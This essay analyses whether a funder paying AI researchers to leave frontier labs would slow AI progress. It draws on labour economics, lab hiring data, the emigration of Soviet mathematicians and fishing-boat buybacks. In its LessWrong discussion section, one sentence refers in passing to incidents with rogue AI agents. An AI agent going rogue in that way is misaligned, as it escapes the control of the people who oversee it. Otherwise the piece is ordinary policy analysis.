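The alternative is that AI does most of the research but can't do all of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of complementary tasks, where doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Some of these tasks require people, though that share shrinks as AI improves.

Suppose people do a tenth of the tasks and AI does the rest. AI then becomes a thousand times more productive at its tasks, while the number of people stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, combined research labour rises only about tenfold, because the tasks people do now limit it almost entirely. Losing 1% of the people would have reduced combined labour by 0.1% before the change, but would reduce it by about 0.99% afterwards.

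Researchers whose old tasks AI has taken over could move to the remaining ones and ease the shortage there, but only if they can do that work. If the last human job is deciding which ideas deserve a large training run, most labs may have few people they would trust with it. Paying those people to leave could then slow progress more than it would today, but it would also be extremely expensive.

AI still seems to need people for some of the harder work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model fastest. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each further 1% had taken about 16 hours of human work,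 mostly on ideas that failed. Six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000, started from a March 2026 record and made only small contributions.

Newer models are better, but not obviously good enough to replace researchers. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The labs are also still hiring researchers and paying them more than a million dollars a year, which would be odd if researchers were about to become unnecessary.

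### Whether progress starts to feed itself

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated when AI's help with research would make progress keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on this index than Opus 4.7. They found that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

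The paper estimates that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude's score rose by 16 points after Anthropic launched its coding agent in early 2025, and a fourfold productivity gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make 9% too high as well. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest models may add more per point than the earlier ones did. The paper concludes that AI progress probably hasn't crossed the threshold yet, but could soon.

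This affects how long the effects of a buyout would last. An idea that nobody discovers while Ilse is away can still be found when she comes back, and it is usually easier to find than the next one, so the field can partly catch up. Leaving out any help from AI, the paper's figures and the 0.7 exponent for parallel work imply that half of the shortfall in methods would be gone about eleven months after the researchers returned.

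If AI adds 9% per point, catching up would take about two years, because the field would also have weaker models to work with. At 15%, the field would never catch up, and above 15% the gap would keep growing after everyone had gone back to work.

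## Whether departing researchers are replaced

The estimates so far assume that the hundred researchers' posts stay empty, but no lab would allow that. The most common objection to a buyout is that the lab just hires somebody else. In its strongest form, the objection is that the labs can afford almost anyone, thousands of able people want to work for them, and the second-best candidate for a job is usually nearly as good as the best. If Ilse leaves, her lab fills her post within a few months. If so many people leave that good candidates run short, pay rises until enough physicists, bankers and students retrain. Ilse's replacement probably worries less about AI than she did. The funder has then spent $4 million on replacing a cautious researcher with a keen one, without delaying the next model.

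ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, apparently plans for such losses. An employee told the business news outlet 36Kr that Seed, the company's AI research division, keeps two teams of similar ability in its core research areas. According to the employee, if a competitor hired away one whole team, the other could fill in, and even someone in a core post could leave with little disruption. The claim comes from Wallstreetcn's article on the Chinese market for AI researchers, *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*.

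However, a lab can fill Ilse's post without replacing everything she did. The replacement rate measures how much of her contribution the lab recovers, so the number of filled posts is poor evidence of it.

### Following one vacancy

Suppose Ilse contributes 100 units of research a year, her teammate Tomas contributes 80, and Priya, at a rival lab, contributes 60. When Ilse leaves, her lab promotes Tomas to her job and hires Priya for his. The rival lab replaces Priya with Wei, a new physics PhD who contributes 40 units in his first year. Both labs fill their vacancies within six months.

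Ilse, Tomas and Priya together produced 240 units a year. Tomas, Priya and Wei produce 180. The field has lost Ilse and gained Wei, and the number of moves in between doesn't matter as long as people take their abilities with them. But if Tomas and Priya each need two months to settle in, the field loses another 23 units in the first year, so the others make up only 17 of Ilse's 100 units. If Wei reaches 70 units in his second year, they make up 70 that year.

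The lab might also give some of Ilse's routine coding to AI agents. This counts as replacement only if the lab would have used the agents less had she stayed, and a lab that already uses them wherever they help can't get much more out of them when she leaves. If the lab recovers 15 units a year this way, the replacement rate is 32% in the first year and 85% in the second, or a little under 60% over the whole buyout.

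These numbers are invented, and the loss may depend as much on Ilse's job as on Ilse herself. If the job came with a large share of the lab's chips, Tomas will produce more in it than he did in his old job, and the loss will be smaller. If Ilse was the person everyone asked when a training run failed, the loss could exceed 100 units.

The earlier estimates of how much progress depends on labour assume that each extra researcher adds less than the average one, so they already account for colleagues picking up a departing researcher's best ideas. Counting this effect again as replacement would understate the effect of a buyout.

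Hiring a replacement can also spread know-how. According to Wallstreetcn, some Chinese researchers explain how their team works when interviewing with a competitor, and interviews have become the most common source of technical leaks. If Ilse's lab interviews ten people from rival labs, it may learn something from the nine it turns down.

### From career advice to economics

People were debating replacement as a problem in career choice long before anyone proposed paying AI researchers to leave. An example on the EA Forum, taken from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good through their work, describes a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. Her true impact is smaller than a hundred lives, because somebody else would probably have taken the job if she hadn't.

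80,000 Hours used replaceability as an argument for taking a well-paid job and giving the money away. It later admitted, in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (July 2015), that it had sometimes presented "a misleadingly simple view". It said it had always thought the importance of replaceability was very uncertain and varied between situations, and it advised readers to focus on other things, such as whether they were suited to the work.

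A researcher who is worried about AI might justify staying at a lab by arguing that she does little harm, since she would be replaced if she left. If she is right, paying her to leave would also do little good. Anyone who thinks a buyout would work has to accept that the researchers who stay are making a difference to AI progress.

80,000 Hours had asked an economist for help by the time it published *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* in 2014. The article examines the narrower question of how many more jobs of a given type are created when one more person joins the pool of candidates. The answer depends on how strongly employers and workers respond to pay, and the same reasoning applies when people leave.

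### What happens to pay and jobs

Suppose L researchers work in the field and a funder pays n of them to leave. At the old rate of pay, the labs still want L people but can find only L − n, so they bid against each other and pay rises by a proportion x. The size of x depends on two elasticities, S and D. When pay rises by 1%, the number of people willing to do the work increases by S% and the number the labs want to employ falls by D%.

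Higher pay brings in S × x × L newcomers and leads the labs to give up D × x × L posts. Pay stops rising when these two numbers together close the gap:

SxL + DxL = n, so x = n / [L(S + D)]

Employment has then fallen by the number of posts the labs gave up, DxL. Putting in the value of x gives

fall in employment = n × D/(S + D)

Newcomers fill the remaining share, S/(S + D). This works for small changes, such as a hundred people leaving a field of ten thousand.

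| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Supply elasticity, S | 0.2 | 2 |
| Demand elasticity, D | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rise in pay | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Newcomers | 29 | 80 |
| Fall in employment | 71 | 20 |
| Share of the cut that persists | 71% | 20% |

In the short run, only people already close to the field can respond, such as an engineer at a cloud company or someone about to retire. In the long run, students can switch into the field. The elasticities are illustrative because there seem to be no good measurements for AI researchers.

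The demand elasticity matters as much as the supply elasticity, and it could be well below 0.5. Labs spend far more on chips than on people, so a small rise in pay might hardly affect how many people they want to hire. If the demand elasticity were 0.1, only a third of the cut would persist in the short run and 5% in the long run, and the objection would be almost entirely right.

But it could also be much higher. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn uses the fraction D/(S + D) for the share of the gains that goes to applicants when somebody new enters a job market. Kuhn also discusses "threshold hiring", in which a firm hires everyone who meets a certain standard. If Ilse's lab hires this way, the person who might have replaced her already has an offer. If D is 5, 96% of the cut would persist in the short run and 71% in the long run.

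OpenAI's 800 or so job openings suggest that a shortage of candidates at least partly limits hiring at the frontier labs. When a researcher leaves, the candidate who fills the vacancy would probably have filled another opening anyway, so the lab still ends up one person short. But some of those openings are for salespeople and lawyers, and a long list of vacancies may only mean that the lab is slow at hiring.

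### Why newcomers take time

High pay does attract people. Wallstreetcn reports that an ordinary algorithm researcher in China expects at least 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), up from 1 million the year before. Doctoral interns in core areas at the biggest companies can get 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, up from an average of 10,000 a month two years earlier. One student earning 5,000 a day, whose boss had told him he could make 3 million a year in a permanent job, said he now wanted to graduate as soon as possible. He had already chosen AI, so the money only made him want to start work sooner, but a younger student who heard about his pay might switch from physics to AI.

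She would then need somewhere to learn. Only companies with ten thousand chips can give her experience of running that many, and a recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews estimates that about a dozen Chinese companies can keep up heavy spending on pretraining. Another recruiter told 36Kr that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run, and a ByteDance recruiter said the company's list of core researchers to pursue in 2024 had a few hundred names. ChinaTechNews also reports that employers have raised their standards and now look almost exclusively for graduates of top universities who went straight to a leading lab and saw projects through under commercial pressure. Awarding more doctorates won't quickly produce more people who meet those standards.

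Anthropic's growth, on the other hand, is evidence that a lab can absorb new researchers quickly. Its pool of researchers grew by about 150% in the year to August 2026, and nearly three-quarters of them had been there less than twelve months. These figures come from People in AI, a data company, and are cited in 宁明亮Seerning (2026), *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. The median researcher had been at Anthropic for 0.8 years, yet its models kept improving. But these researchers had 12 to 16 years of professional experience on average, far more than most new entrants to the field will have.

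For a two-year buyout, the true figure probably lies between those in the table's two columns. If the share of posts that newcomers fill rises steadily from 29% to 80% over four years, it averages about 41% in the first two. The field would then lose about 117 of the 200 researcher-years the funder pays for. Extending the contracts for a third year would cost as much as each of the first two years but remove only another 39 researcher-years.

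Those figures are headcounts. If each newcomer contributes 60% as much as the person who left, newcomers replace about 25% of the lost work over the two years. AI agents and longer hours might add 15 percentage points, bringing the replacement rate to about 40%. With D at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same calculation gives about 60%. Half is a reasonable round figure for researchers of average ability, though the true rate could be much higher or lower.

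When Ilse comes back after two years, Wei will still be there. Suppose that 30 newcomers have trained because of the buyout and want to stay. The same short-run elasticities imply that about 21 of them would be in jobs that wouldn't otherwise have existed, so the field would be slightly larger than if the funder had done nothing. Those 21 extra people would need more than five years to make up 117 researcher-years, and slightly lower pay would discourage other entrants in the meantime. Still, some of the delay would be undone after the programme ended.

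The supply of AI researchers may never have time to adjust fully to higher pay. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers think they have only a limited time to earn high pay before AI automates more of their work. Students deciding whether to start a five-year doctorate have even more reason to worry about this, which should make supply less responsive to pay than in most professions. The same worry gives people who could move into AI next month a reason to do so quickly.

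### Too few posts or too few people

How fully a field replaces researchers who leave depends largely on whether it is short of jobs or people. In one well-studied case, the field was short of jobs, and researchers were arriving rather than leaving.

More than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and 336 of them went to the United States. Between 1992 and 2008, those 336 published an average of 20 more papers each than American mathematicians. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran studied how much these immigrants added to American mathematics.

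They used the careers of American mathematicians up to 1991 to predict that the same people would publish 9,482 papers a year from 1992 to 1999. The Americans actually published 8,875 a year and the émigrés 371, for a total of about 9,245. Even with hundreds of excellent new researchers, American mathematics produced slightly fewer papers than predicted without them, though the difference was not statistically significant. A separate prediction for the years up to 2008 was slightly below actual output, and that difference wasn't significant either.

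The Americans who were harmed were mostly those working on the same subjects as the Soviets. Together they published about 1,050 fewer papers a year than predicted, while those whose work overlapped least published about 350 more. Many of those harmed were young and had no permanent post. Some moved to weaker universities, where they had more teaching and fewer useful colleagues, and some left research altogether.

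The slow growth in posts explains much of this. Doctorate-granting mathematics departments employed 6,008 full-time staff with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, so a university that hired a Soviet mathematician usually had to forgo employing someone else. D in the formula was therefore close to zero.

The objection that departing researchers would be replaced looks very strong for American mathematics in 1991, when 12% of the year's new doctorates were unemployed. If 336 mathematicians had left American universities that year, their departments would have had no trouble filling the posts, and the number of papers might hardly have changed.

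AI labs don't have a fixed number of posts, however. According to the Zeki figures that Nolan reported, research and engineering headcount has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at DeepMind. When a professor retires, a mathematics department can fill the vacant post, but a lab that doubles in size every year can hire any good enough researcher it can persuade to join, whether or not anyone leaves, so departing researchers are much harder to replace. A shortage of chips might have the same effect as a fixed number of posts if every researcher is waiting to run experiments, but the low labour share in the earlier estimates already allows for that.

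A count of papers also misses cases where only one person can help. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, could help because Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. If Reshetikhin had stayed in Leningrad, another mathematician would have had his visiting post at Harvard and published papers, but Diaconis would still have been stuck.

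### What happened when labs lost people

In 2025 Meta made enormous offers to its rivals' researchers. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple. Ten came from OpenAI, among them Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. Microsoft also hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google, and Elon Musk's xAI hired over a dozen from Meta, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

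OpenAI had no trouble finding other people. Nolan reported, using Zeki's data, that OpenAI hired 5.7 people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left, while Anthropic hired 22. Some of Meta's prized recruits also left soon after joining, a few of them for OpenAI.

Those ratios mostly measure growth rather than replacement, because OpenAI would have hired most of the same people if nobody had left. Working out how far it replaced the ten who went to Meta would require knowing how many extra people it hired because they left, and what the ten would have done had they stayed. Nobody outside the company knows either of these things.

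Meta's turnover is a better guide to how fast a big company can refill posts when it isn't growing. People in AI, as reported by 宁明亮Seerning, counted 778 research scientists joining Meta and 785 leaving in the year to August 2026. Hires equalled 99% of departures, after the most expensive recruiting campaign in the industry. The count is rough because it relies on LinkedIn profiles and keyword searches. Zeki's figure for 2025 is three hires for every leaver, but it covers a different period and includes engineers.

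A buyout of 100 people spread evenly over five labs would take 20 from each. Meta lost that many research scientists about every nine days, so the buyout would add little to its usual hiring. This strongly supports the objection that labs would replace the people who left. But Meta can refill posts at this rate partly because researchers at other labs are also changing jobs. When Meta and Google hire from each other, both fill a vacancy but the number of researchers in the field stays the same, so these hires can't make up for people who leave the field.

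Small labs find it harder to cope with departures. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in its first big funding round. By April 2026 Meta had hired five of its founding members, including Joshua Gross, who had built its main product, according to Invezz's *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions* (2026). That summer Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. According to Axios, The Information reported days later that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Her departure was a serious loss for Thinking Machines, but the field lost very little and may have gained, since OpenAI has far more chips for her to use.

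A lab can replace departing researchers with people who have different skills, as DeepMind did. Specialists in language models and in models that handle images and sound made up 19.2% of those who left in the year to August 2026 and 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one who left, so on these percentages it hired about 31 specialists for every 19 who left, although Zeki called the change a net loss. The number of specialists was therefore growing even as the lab became less specialised in language models.

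Departures also do some damage that headcounts don't measure. Axios points out that research depends on trust and long-standing teams, and that departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay. *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (Axios, 2026) notes that one prominent departure can also set off others. But most people who follow a departing colleague join that colleague's new lab, and a researcher who has gone home for two years has no jobs to offer them.

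### Moves and exits

By February 2026, half of xAI's founders had left. CNN reported that two announced their departures within 24 hours, and at least five other employees did so in the same week. Musk said he had reorganised the company to speed up its growth, and that this had meant parting ways with some people. Where they went next matters to a funder, because the field loses a few weeks of work when a researcher moves to another lab, but loses all of a researcher's future work when they retire, less whatever newcomers make up.

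A buyout pays researchers to leave frontier research, but almost all the available turnover data cover moves between labs. Of the people who left DeepMind, 60% went to three competitors, so at most 40% left frontier research. The true figure is probably much lower, because that 40% includes people who went to Microsoft, smaller labs and start-ups.

Moves between companies can also speed up the field. Zhou Chang worked on models that combine text and images at Alibaba before joining ByteDance in 2024, for a package worth at least 10 million yuan a year. Wallstreetcn credits him with rapidly improving ByteDance's work on such models, which became the basis of its successful video generator, Seedance. If Zhou had taken a buyout instead, Alibaba would still have lost him, and ByteDance would have had to do more of that work without his help. The mild effect of ordinary turnover on progress is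 therefore a poor guide to what would happen if researchers left the field.

Some departures in China have been exits from frontier AI work, or close to it. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed in about a year. ChinaTechNews reports that roughly 30 joined Tencent and a smaller group went to Alibaba. Other senior people who left ByteDance founded companies, mostly avoiding the crowded market for general models. At Baidu, a vice president left after nearly two decades to run the AI institute of Sany, which makes heavy machinery. He now applies AI in manufacturing and has largely stopped advancing the frontier, though no safety funder paid him to leave. Moonshot and DeepSeek, two of China's leading model developers, have lost far fewer people.

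One large Chinese company has tried something close to a hostile buyout. An employee told 36Kr that the company had identified a competitor's ten most important people and tried to hire all of them. It encouraged those who wouldn't join to start their own companies and offered to help them find investors, since that would also weaken the competitor. There is no report of how well this worked, but the company was evidently betting that its competitor couldn't quickly replace those ten people.

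ByteDance's spare teams also suggest that departing researchers are hard to replace quickly. Keeping two groups of expensive researchers where one would do makes sense only if losing a group would hurt the company and hiring another would take too long. ByteDance can replace people who leave because it pays for their replacements in advance. If a buyout made other labs do the same, they would spend more money but also have more researchers.

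### Buying the next mine as well

Climate economists call the replacement problem leakage. If a group of countries mines less coal, the price rises and other countries mine more. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) gives the share of the cut that other producers make up as S′/(S′ − D′), where S′ and D′ are the slopes of the other countries' supply and demand. Since D′ is negative, this formula has the same form as the one for the share of departing researchers whom newcomers replace.

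Most estimates put leakage from climate policies at between 5% and 25%. One long-term study in which firms could enter and leave the market found it could reach 130%, meaning the policy would increase emissions.

Harstad's answer is for the countries that want less coal burned to buy the foreign deposits that are only just worth mining, and leave the coal in the ground. The owners will sell cheaply because they would have made little profit. When the buyers then cut their own production and the price rises a little, nobody else has a nearly profitable mine to open, so production elsewhere doesn't increase and the leakage stops.

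A funder who copied this would pay people who were about to enter the field, as well as those already in it. With the long-run elasticities, pay has to rise by 2% before the labs employ a hundred fewer people. At that level of pay, another 400 people would want to join, so the funder has to pay those 400 to stay out as well as paying the original hundred to leave. The 400 would cost little per person because they were nearly indifferent to joining. Each would gain at most 2% of a researcher's pay by joining, and 1% on average. At the $2 million a year used earlier for an average researcher, that is $20,000 each. Preventing replacement would therefore add $8 million a year, or 4%, to the $200 million a year for the original hundred.

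This would be a bargain if the funder could find the 400. But nobody can tell which 400 of the world's physicists, programmers and students are about to join an AI lab, and anyone who heard about the $20,000 would have a reason to say they were. Coal deposits are easier to target because they stay in place and a geologist can estimate what they would cost to mine. Harstad recognises a similar weakness in his own plan. A higher price encourages countries to look for new deposits, which makes the result less efficient unless the buyers can pay them not to look. Universities produce new researchers every year even without such an incentive.

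A tonne of coal also does much the same damage whichever mine it comes from, whereas researchers differ enormously in how much they contribute to AI progress. A country that has sold a deposit inside its borders may be tempted to seize it back, and Harstad suggests leasing the deposit in that case. Paying a researcher month by month is much like leasing, because she can go back to capabilities work whenever she likes.

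The idea is more practical for rare skills. If only a few hundred people can lead a large training run, most of their potential successors already work beside them, and a well-informed insider could name them. To remove that skill from a lab, a funder would have to make offers to Tomas and the other likely successors at the same time as Ilse. Unlike the owners of Harstad's marginal mines, these successors already have very well-paid jobs and would want millions each.

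## Ways the payments could backfire

A buyout could do damage in several ways. It might take the most cautious people out of the labs, draw others into the field, lead recipients to start a new lab, or turn the companies against everyone who wants them to slow down. If a lab just replaces everyone who takes the money, the funder has wasted a fortune but hasn't made AI any more dangerous.

### Losing the people who worry

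In 2026 Leo Gao of OpenAI suggested on LessWrong that safety staff at the labs should pledge not to work on capabilities, and to take on a safety project only if they thought it would do more good than harm. Someone replied that these staff should just quit. Another commenter thought this was bad advice because a worried employee's replacement will be almost as competent and much less worried. If many such people had quit earlier, the commenter argued, the recent incidents with rogue AI agents would have happened about a year later, but at labs that disclosed less and covered up more. Someone on the same side of the argument guessed that if only worried people left, progress would slow by 1% and the field's awareness of risk would fall by 10%.

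The earlier headcounts give similar proportions. If 1,000 of the 10,000 capabilities researchers are worried about AI, and all 100 people who take a buyout come from that group, the field loses 1% of its researchers and 10% of its worried ones. But losing 1% of researchers would slow progress by only about 0.1%, and by about half that once the labs had hired replacements, so the guess was too favorable to buyouts.

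To compare the two effects, suppose Ilse's research does one unit of harm a year. If she leaves and others make up half of her work, the harm falls by half a unit. But she may also prevent some harm by being there, for example by persuading her manager to test a model for another month. Her departure makes things worse if she was preventing more than half a unit. For a whole programme, the break-even point is

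harm prevented per worried researcher = (1 − replacement rate) / share of leavers who are worried

If everyone who leaves is worried about AI, the programme does net harm only if each of them would have prevented more than half a unit by staying. If only one in ten is worried, as in the field as a whole, the threshold rises to five units for each worried researcher.

Reaching half a unit may not take much work. One participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that a unit of safety work does about twenty times as much good as a unit of capabilities work does harm. If that's right, Ilse would reach the threshold by spending an hour a week on making her lab safer, provided nobody else would have done that work. But that is only one person's guess, and plenty of worried engineers presumably don't spend even an hour a week on safety.

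OpenAI's history offers some evidence for both sides. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety. In May 2024 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned too, and OpenAI disbanded the team. By July 2026 Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the *Pacing the Frontier* petition. Worried people moving from OpenAI to Anthropic would produce roughly this difference, although Anthropic would probably attract more of them anyway.

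On the other hand, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that OpenAI never gave Leike and Sutskever's team the resources it had promised. If Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, couldn't get his team what the company had publicly promised, an ordinary pretraining engineer with private doubts is unlikely to achieve much. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who join a lab intending to do only safety work have badly misunderstood what the lab wants from them.

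People who stay may also change their minds to suit their jobs. In another forum discussion, a former News Corp whistleblower expected more worried recruits to become enthusiasts at the labs than whistleblowers. Their opponent replied that several OpenAI employees had already spoken out, and that one whistleblower does more good than several converts do harm. Both could easily be right, in which case a funder should not pay the few likely whistleblowers to leave.

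People can also do good by leaving. Kokotajlo writes in his LessWrong profile that he quit OpenAI because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. A commenter in the discussion of Gao's pledge thought he had achieved more by quitting than he could have by staying, which is plausible. But people listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had been willing to give up most of his family's wealth. A researcher whom a safety funder pays $4 million to resign will be asked in interviews whether they left for the money.

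*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, a LessWrong post, sorts attempts to slow AI by whom they affect. A government ban affects everyone, or at least a large group not selected for caring about AI risk. An appeal to conscience affects only people with a conscience. A buyout falls between the two, depending on how much it pays. The worried engineer in the earlier example would accept $9.5 million, but a colleague with the same job who isn't worried would need the full $12.5 million. A $10 million offer would therefore get only the worried engineer, while a $13 million offer would get both.

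So a cheap buyout does the most damage to the labs' caution, and avoiding that damage costs about a third more per person. A funder who wants to avoid it should look for people who are very good at training models and have no strong feelings about the work, and should turn down anyone who helps decide when a model is safe to release, even if they are keen to leave. This conflicts with the earlier idea of appealing to conscience, which would attract better researchers, but ones whose departure would do the most harm to safety at the labs.

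Some worried people could refuse capabilities work without leaving. Gao said he had followed roughly the rules in his pledge during five years at OpenAI. If a lab stopped paying others who did the same, a strike fund like the one suggested for *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* could support them. They would then still be at the lab when it decided whether to release its next model.

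### Joining in order to be paid to leave

For decades, governments have paid fishermen to stop fishing. When there are too many boats and too few fish, a government buys some of the boats or licences so that the remaining fishermen can make a living and the fish can recover. In several of these programmes, the effect did not last.

Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005), in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, showed in a theoretical model that government buybacks of fishing boats generally harm both fish stocks and the economics of the fishery once fishermen come to expect them. A fisherman who expects the government to buy his boat if the fishing is bad takes less risk in buying one, so he buys a boat he would otherwise have done without. The government may then spend its money removing boats that were bought only because fishermen expected a buyback.

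A government can't solve this problem by promising never to buy back fishing boats again. Once there are too many boats, it has the same reason to buy them as it had the first time, and fishermen know this. Economists call this a time consistency problem. One possible remedy is to give each fisherman a tradable share of the total permitted catch, so that he gains little by buying a bigger boat. Clark, Munro and colleagues concluded in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* that even this could not be relied on to remove the problem completely.

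AI researchers have less need than trawler owners of the insurance a buyout provides, because a trawler has little use besides fishing, while someone who can train a language model can find other work. But a student who expects AI to take over research in five years might be reassured that a charity pays researchers to leave, and so be more willing to enter the field.

The size of the effect depends on how generous the payments are. Suppose a funder pays n of the L researchers in the field to leave every two years, and everyone has the same chance of getting an offer. Each payment exceeds what the recipient gives up by B, and two years' pay is W. The prospect of an offer then makes the job more attractive by the equivalent of a pay rise of (n/L) × (B/W). If S is the supply elasticity from the earlier model of pay and jobs, the number of extra people who want to join is

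S × L × (n/L) × (B/W) = n × S × B/W

With a long-run supply elasticity of 2, two years' pay of $4 million and payments that are $1 million too generous, that is half of n, so for every hundred people the funder pays to leave, another fifty want to join because of the programme. The ratio doesn't depend on L or n, so the problem is proportionally as large for a small programme as for a large one. In the short run, with an elasticity of 0.2, only five more people would want to join for every hundred paid to leave. A one-off surprise offer is therefore fairly safe, while a permanent programme that overpays could undo its own effect.

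The payments could backfire faster if people already in the field delay leaving in the hope of being paid. In the earlier example, 200 researchers were going to leave within two years anyway. If each stayed three months longer, they would do 50 more researcher-years of capabilities work. The 50 people whom the programme persuaded to leave would remove 100 researcher-years over two years, so the delays would cancel half the effect, even before counting any replacements for those who left.

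If a safety funder started paying researchers to leave, a lab that had been considering offering its own unpaid sabbaticals might drop the idea. Something similar reportedly happened in fishing. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, a review of programmes around the world, says Norwegian boat owners had a preliminary plan to pay for a buyback themselves until they learned that the government was willing to pay. The review calls this evidence anecdotal.

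The review also found that owners often sold old boats that were in poor repair and bad at catching fish. Many sellers were near the end of their careers and would soon have stopped anyway. Programmes that bought only licences often got unused ones. *Do fishing vessel buyback programs work* (Holland, Gudmundsson and Gates, 1999) surveyed buybacks in several countries and found that they had similar aims but very different designs, and that good design could improve the results.

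Fishing buyback programs often made the mistake of paying by the size of the boat. An inefficient owner gives up less profit than an efficient one with the same boat but receives the same price, so he sells first. Paying by past catch or revenue works better. A funder who pays every researcher the same amount is making the equivalent mistake. Ideally, the funder should pay more to those who have contributed more, although a researcher's contribution is much harder to measure than a boat's catch.

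In New England, the government bought groundfish boats but didn't stop owners of idle boats from starting to fish. Another 62 vessels then became active and replaced as much as two-thirds of the fishing capacity the government had bought, according to *Commercial Fisheries*, a June 2000 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The GAO also surveyed the sellers and found that nine were mainly catching lobster.

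New England required sellers to surrender their federal fishing permits and to scrap their boats, sink them or commit them to another use, but several sellers used the money to buy new boats and go back to fishing. Australian fishermen who sold unused licences in one trawl fishery apparently spent the proceeds on improving their active boats. Ilse could likewise invest her $4 million in a friend's AI start-up without breaking a promise to stay out of research. Her contract should therefore also limit how she uses the money, at least while the payments last.

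Paying some AI researchers to leave could raise the pay of those who stay, which could draw new people into the field. Fishing buybacks carry a similar risk. *Buybacks in Fisheries* points out that fewer boats share the same income after a buyback. Without a limit on entry, those profits attract new boats. On the US Pacific coast, an industry-financed buyback in 2003 removed enough trawlers to restore the profits of the rest. A later government study found that the gains justified the cost once the remaining owners also had individual shares of the catch. The buyback succeeded by making the people who stayed richer, which a funder who wants less AI research should hope to avoid. A government can close a fishery to newcomers, but AI research has no licensing system that could keep them out.

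A funder can at least keep newcomers out of its own programme. To be eligible in New England, owners had to show that at least 65% of their fishing revenue came from groundfish in three of the four years from 1991 to 1994. A buyout of AI researchers could similarly be open only to people who were doing capabilities research a year before it was announced. Joining the field after that date would not make anyone eligible, though people might still join if they expected a second round with a later cutoff. Applications should close after a few weeks, so that people about to leave have no reason to wait for the next opportunity. If another round is necessary, the funder could announce in advance that it will pay less, which the fisheries review suggests as a way to discourage sellers from holding out.

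An auction could reduce overpayment. Each researcher would state the payment she would accept to leave, and the funder would take the lowest bids, adjusted for how much each person contributes. Without that adjustment, the winners would be people with idle projects or strong worries about AI, which would make the first problem worse.

### Founding the next lab

A researcher who is paid to leave a lab keeps her know-how, whereas a government that buys out a fishing boat can sink it. Some people who left labs because they were worried about AI have used their know-how to build more of it.

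Anthropic is by far the most important case. Lazzaro describes its founders as two OpenAI executives who left in 2020 over safety, and others went with them. Anthropic has done a lot of safety research, and its supporters argue that it has pushed other labs to be more careful. But within a few years it also became one of the strongest competitors in the AI race, so it would have been badly wrong to count the 2020 departures as a loss to capabilities research.

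Later departures have followed a similar pattern, with smaller effects so far. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, in what Lazzaro describes as almost the same job. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build AI far more capable than people and make it safe. Mira Murati also left OpenAI and started Thinking Machines Lab. A researcher who resigns out of sincere worry may still be training models elsewhere a month later.

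A buyout would make departing researchers less likely to join or found a competitor while the payments lasted. Researchers who simply resign have no such incentive to stay out of the field, and most of those who left DeepMind went to its competitors. A researcher who would lose $2 million by founding a start-up this year might well wait. Some of what she knows would also go out of date in two years.

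The risk is greater when the contracts end. Suppose a funder had paid Anthropic's founders to stay out of the field for two years, starting at the end of 2020. They would have been free to return around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, just as investors were becoming eager to fund an alternative. By then they might have lost touch or found other things to do, but they might also have started the same company with much more money.

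A buyout could even make it easier to assemble a founding team for a new AI lab. A hundred experienced researchers would become free on the same day, most of them rich and many convinced that the existing labs were reckless. If the funder had held dinners for them, they would also know each other. Some of them could plausibly decide to start their own lab, believing they would run it more responsibly.

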